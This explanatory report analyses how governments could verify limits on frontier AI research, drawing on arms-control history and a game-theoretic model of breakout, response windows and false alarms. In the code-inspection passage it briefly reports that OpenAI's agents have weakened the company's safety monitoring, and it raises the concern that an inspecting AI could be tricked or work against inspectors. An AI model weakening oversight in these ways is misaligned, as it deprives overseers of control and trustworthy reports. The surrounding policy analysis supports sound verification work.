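Other groups also want limits on research. On September 24, 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The most detailed study of how to check such limits is Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Scher leaves open exactly what governments should ban, but considers three kinds of violator: a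 secret state project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics with few resources who may break the rules out of conviction.

Research leaves several traces. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and they write down ideas and results. They also need rare skills. Scher thinks it's reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, so others might notice if a government recruited many of the best for a secret project. Some violators would even publish their work. If models keep improving when compute and research are supposed to be frozen, someone may be breaking the rules, though an evaluation alone can't prove it.

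Monitoring chips could miss some research. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to be sure a method works.

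Scher lists 28 measures, five of which support verification without being verification in the usual sense. These are some of the most relevant.

| Measure | How it would work | Scher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer rewards, anonymity and asylum for families | Easy to start, and among the best ways to find secret projects |
| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials, perhaps with an observer from their own country | Easy to start |
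| Records | Companies keep meeting notes, code changes and logs for inspectors to request | Easier to accept than resident auditors, but weaker evidence |
| Code inspection | An AI reads all of a company's code and reports only likely violations | Among the best methods for known companies |
| Review of training | Inspectors look for new methods in runs on monitored chips | Especially valuable, but blind to hidden chips |
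| Signed statements | At least five employees from different divisions declare that no banned research is under way | Cheap, but useless against a skilled adversary |

Code inspection would need more development than the table suggests. Inspectors must be sure that the AI reads all the code every time, that nobody can trick it, and that it isn't working against them. The last is a real concern because OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's safety monitoring.

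Whistleblowing and interviews could start much sooner, but they might not uncover a secret project. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for many years until a defector revealed it, and a secret AI project could be far smaller. However, the MIRI draft is designed to offer whistleblowers a large reward and a safe home for their families, which Soviet scientists could not expect.

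Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If so, a ban could slow progress a great deal even if inspectors missed some violations. But it would do much less to reassure a government that mainly fears one secret project run by a rival state.

### Whether AI researchers are easier to watch

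Verification might become easier as AI systems take over more of the research because, unlike people, they need chips even to come up with ideas. Inspectors would already be watching chips, and could scan everything the models write for signs of banned research, as AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

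This argument has some support, because how much some methods help depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers have to test such a method at many sizes to learn how much it helps. The largest tests would need the chips that are hardest to hide, however clever the AI researchers were.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits within the 1,280 GB of memory that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. At the speed assumed in the last section (100,000 tokens a second from 128 chips), a group of 16 chips could run 250 AI researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second continuously. If half the chips' time went to experiments, that would be enough for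 about 100 projects a year of the size that produced half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Automation also removes the evidence that a secret project's researchers would leave. Such a project now needs chips and scarce experts, who have to leave their jobs or keep the work secret from colleagues. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a good enough model.

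AI research is easier to watch only if inspectors monitor nearly all the chips that could run it, or if the capable models have not spread. The MIRI draft relied on the second condition, judging in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially. That is no longer safe to assume, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Anthropic can still keep its best models to itself, but the leading open models are only months behind the public frontier. An agreement that began after open models could do research alone would have to control how people used them, which Barnett considers much harder than preventing their training.

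### The cost to science and privacy

Most of the people being monitored would be innocent. Suppose inspectors screen 50,000 researchers, 50 of whom are breaking the rules, with a test that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag 40 violators and about 2,500 innocent people. Scher suggests research into lie detection, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but accepts that polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable. In this example, following up every flag would mean investigating about 2,540 people, which would itself be a heavy burden.

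Some other measures are more intrusive. High-risk researchers might have to install monitoring software, leave their phones outside secure rooms, and submit their results before publication. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, which is a good reason to start with them.

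Scher, Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect nuclear plants, and that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in a few hands. The comparison with nuclear research is only partly reassuring. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The United States also used its arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996 despite encryption's many ordinary uses, but general AI methods have even more of these.

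Governments could reduce the harm by limiting only automated research that is likely to pose severe risks, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing models. The proposal would leave most academics unaffected, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each project, and improvements in safety and capability often overlap.

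It is also unclear whether anyone can define the threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet researchers doubted that governments could define effective red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A broad ban avoids that problem but covers more harmless work, and it leaves researchers to guess whether an inspector will count their work as banned.

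## How likely and how fast detection must be

Inspectors would miss some violations of an AI agreement, because small groups of chips are easy to hide and rules on research are hard to define. How much this matters depends on what a violator can gain before the others respond. Verification is *adequate* if it would reveal any significant violation early enough for the other parties to deny the violator the benefit. To apply this standard, governments have to decide how large a violation must be to count as significant, how much time they would have to respond, and how likely they must be to detect it in that time.

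### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials developed a standard for adequate verification during arms control talks with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, it required high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger (Woolf, 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Officials expressed adequacy in five levels of confidence, from very low to high (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

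In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman consider verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. Their example is a secret Soviet weapon that had to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A major weapons programme also took about ten years or more, so a warning would probably come early.

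The 6% figure is too optimistic, because a state that can hide one stage can probably hide the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has an excellent hiding place, where each stage has only a 10% chance of being discovered. Otherwise, each stage has a 60% chance. The average is still 50% per stage, but the chance of missing all four stages rises to 15%. A secret AI project might also take months rather than ten years, so detecting it at the last stage could be too late.

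The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes the new standard as stricter, with an emphasis on on-site inspection. According to Woolf, officials believed the Soviet Union might break rules even when it gained no military advantage. They wanted to detect those violations too, because the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will.

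Woolf found the two standards quite similar in practice. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations (both quoted in Hafemeister, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). Baker's addition would suit rules on the pace of AI. A company that ended every waiting period a few days early would gain little each time, but the pattern would be a reason to watch it more closely.

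Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that he had high confidence in the verification of the INF Treaty. Two years later, East Germany announced that it was scrapping its Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The United States learned only then that three Eastern European countries had such missiles, 72 in all. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. The United States called this a probable violation, but still judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

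Officials have been reluctant to say how large a violation would have to be to matter. When the Senate considered START I, the director of central intelligence could neither confirm nor refute Soviet figures for missiles in storage. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the military risk minimal but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee would have preferred the Joint Chiefs to decide this before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios.

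The administration called START I effectively verifiable anyway, largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia seemed neither able nor motivated to cheat. The committee wrote that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. Ten years later, the United States signed the Moscow Treaty without verification provisions because it thought neither side had any interest in evading the treaty. The United States and China could hardly assume this about an AI agreement in 2026, so they would need a stricter standard than the Senate accepted in 1992.

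### A model of the decision to cheat

A *breakout* is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. The *response window* is the time the other parties have to counter it effectively. Gan combines the two in a model of a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country can keep its promise or secretly advance.

Gan compares the outcomes by assuming that each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. If both countries make the same choice, they share control equally. If only one advances and the other does not respond in time, the one that advances gets full control. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

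| What the country does | What its rival does | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks out | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperates | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

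Now suppose that monitoring turns up evidence of a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, at random times. The chance of finding nothing during a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and both end up racing. Write *C* for the value of cooperating, *T* for breaking out and *R* for racing. A country has no reason to cheat if

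e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*.

Solving for *m* gives

*m* ≥ ξ / *w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)].

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. In the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Halving the response window means the countries need twice the rate of findings.

Monitoring also costs each country η for every unit of *m*. Neither will join if this costs more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so

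*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, which gives an upper limit of 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. The agreement is possible only if the minimum needed to deter cheating is below this limit.

### Why a 32% chance of detection can deter

At the start of the pause, the response window is 12 months, so the minimum rate is 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of detecting a breakout in time is only 32%.

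That is enough in the model because a country loses more if it is caught cheating than it gains if it isn't. An undetected breakout raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while a detected one lowers it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. With a 32% chance of detection, the expected gain and loss cancel out. Monitoring at this level lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing.

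If a country does break out, however, it has a 68% chance of succeeding. That matters because a government might try even though the model predicts that neither will. It might overestimate its ability to hide, or want control of AI more than its rival realises. Those odds would not meet Nitze's standard of high confidence.

To keep the chance of a successful breakout below β, the countries need at least ln(1/β) / *w* findings a month. The table applies this to the 12-month window.

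| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings needed a month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 6.7 |

Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, and at the monitoring cost Gan assumes, even a 50% chance of timely detection would cost slightly more than that. The countries would pay for at most a 49% chance. They would pay for a 90% chance only if monitoring cost less than 30% as much.

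Detection might be cheap inside known companies. AI Frontiers compares hiding a forbidden training run from resident inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. If that is right, most of the money could go toward looking for hidden sites, where detection is much less certain.

### The clock

The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Each additional chip speeds up research less than the last, so this growth doubles research speed only once a year.

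At first, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. The table shows how the catch-up time changes, which is also the response window if the leader can restart at once.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
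|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months and the last column falls below 1.0, the value of racing. The countries could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh their gains from the agreement.

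If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. The model stops there because only 4.2 months of the pause remain, too little time for a secret project to catch up before everyone restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start.

The leader's response time matters almost as much. If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. The agreement also lasts only until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

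A fixed deadline for detection would therefore go out of date. Suppose the countries agree at the start that inspectors must detect a breakout within a year. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower caught up more than a month before they found out. Cochran objected to the IAEA's one-month goal on similar grounds, although the time needed to make a bomb part has changed little since 1945.

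The countries could make the catch-up time shrink more slowly by limiting new chips as well as training, which would also reduce the overhang at the end of the pause. In the model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing altogether. Better algorithms would make it shrink faster. Gan assumes that a country keeping its promise does no capability research, but if such research continued unnoticed, the catch-up time would shrink faster than the table shows.

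Both countries could also do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk assumed for cooperation raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. Inspecting the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer if the increase were less than 27%.

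### How far to trust the dates

The estimate of month 18.9 is illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs without evidence about what governments want. If each country valued control at 6 instead of 4, cooperating would be worth 3.4, breaking out 4.8 and racing 1.6. The countries would then need a window of at least 8.63 months, and the agreement would last only until about month 12.

The result also changes a great deal when Gan uses the risks from the simulation instead of the milder ones in the payoff table. In the simulation, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed pause. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower break out than restart its own programme, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to restart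 believable. The agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

In a safer scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to resume racing is believable from the start, but the countries gain less by cooperating, and the agreement fails almost immediately, at month 0.1. An agreement therefore lasts long only if governments see a race as dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that they would refuse to resume it.

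It is also unclear whether overtaking a paused leader would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, the follower can break out on the first day and pass the paused leader, but if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, for example to attack or coerce the leader. If it can't, the leader has much longer to respond than the simulation allows.

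But the window may be much shorter between countries of similar strength. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That agreement could never start at the assumed cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

A single training run might shorten the window further. If a 29-day run on 100,000 hidden chips were enough to gain a decisive advantage, the countries would need about 0.4 findings a month, which would cost seven times what either would accept.

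The model also has only two countries. With three, each would have to monitor two others. If that doubled the money and effort each country spent on monitoring without increasing its gain, the agreement could not start. Gan counts only this money and effort, and leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

### Whether anyone would respond

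Detection does not deter a government that expects no serious consequences if it is caught. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that a government tempted to cheat must also fear consequences that outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reports that Iklé later distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response puts both sides where they would have been without the treaty, while a punitive response leaves the violator worse off than that. Iklé doubted that restoration would deter much, because a violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

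Gan's response is restorative, since both countries go back to racing. In the example, it deters cheating only because a race is worth much less than the pause. A punitive response would allow weaker monitoring. If a country caught cheating ended up with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough.

Woolf reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s doubted the United States would respond to violations, however closely it watched, because they expected it to lack either the military capability or the political will. Gan assumes that a country always restarts after detecting cheating in time, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But if a country considering cheating thinks a restart is only 50% likely, the chance of detection has to rise from 32% to 64%, which the countries would not pay for. The agreement is possible only if that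 country thinks a restart is at least 65% likely.

A government might well hesitate to restart, because in the payoff table restarting raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, and that risk was the reason for the pause. Companies might also need months to move chips and staff back to training. A government could make its threat to restart more believable by keeping a trained team and a secured data centre ready, but the other side's inspectors would have to make sure the team hadn't already resumed training.

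Adding more parties to a treaty would make a response to violations less certain. Roberts observes that countries not directly threatened by a violation may see little reason to enforce a treaty, as when East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's weapons. A country with no frontier AI company might similarly prefer to keep trading with the violator.

### False alarms

The model assumes that every finding is true, but arms control monitoring has produced false findings. In 1975, American intelligence suspected the Soviet Union of trying to blind US satellites with lasers, but the light came from large fires along broken gas pipelines.

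The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests took longer to resolve. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on the subject in 1987, recalls that government agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. President Reagan broke the tie by accusing them of a "likely" violation. American measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 supported the seismologists who had disputed the charge, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew it in 1990. Hafemeister believes the accusation was political, because it helped the US government resist calls for a complete test ban.

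As with the screening of researchers, most alarms will be false if violations are rare. Suppose there is a secret AI project in 2% of months, and the monitoring system has a 50% chance of raising an alarm in those months and a 5% chance in other months. Over 1,000 months, the results would be as follows.

| | Months | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret project under way | 20 | 10 |
| No secret project | 980 | 49 |

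Only 10 of the 59 alarms, or 17%, are true. A more suspicious government might put the chance of a secret project at 20% instead of 2%. It would then expect 100 true alarms and 40 false ones, so it would consider any alarm 71% likely to be true. Two governments could therefore disagree about the same alarm without either being dishonest.

If every alarm ended the pause, the agreement would probably collapse by accident. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, two honest countries have a 46% chance of at least one in the first year and an 84% chance over 36 months. In Gan's example, the countries give up 0.86 for monitoring to gain 1.5, so they would refuse to join if they put the chance of a false alarm ending the pause above about 43%.

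A separate investigation would help. Suppose it confirms 80% of true alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. Of the 59 alarms, it would confirm 8 true ones and between 2 and 3 false ones, so a confirmed alarm would be right about 77% of the time. But the system would catch 40% of secret projects in a given month instead of 50%. An investigation also uses up part of the response window. If it takes two months, Gan's agreement ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9, just as it does with a two-month delay in restarting.

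Investigators would also have to convince other governments. According to Roberts, many American allies came to distrust US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove its "Yellow Rain" allegations about Soviet chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Allies may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. Evidence about a secret AI project could be especially hard to share if it came from spies or contained company secrets.

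Governments can act on suspicion before they have proof. Milburn and Watman argued that the United States could begin with a warning, a request for an explanation or a demand to correct the problem. They thought the reply would be evidence, since a government with nothing to hide should be forthcoming. But this evidence can mislead. Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons left to hide.

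For AI, a weak alarm could lead to an immediate visit or a temporary power cut at the suspected data centre, while a full restart would require confirmation. Cutting the power would stop work at the site during the investigation, so the delay would harm the other side much less. This doesn't work for a suspected project at an unknown site, because the project would continue while investigators looked for the chips.
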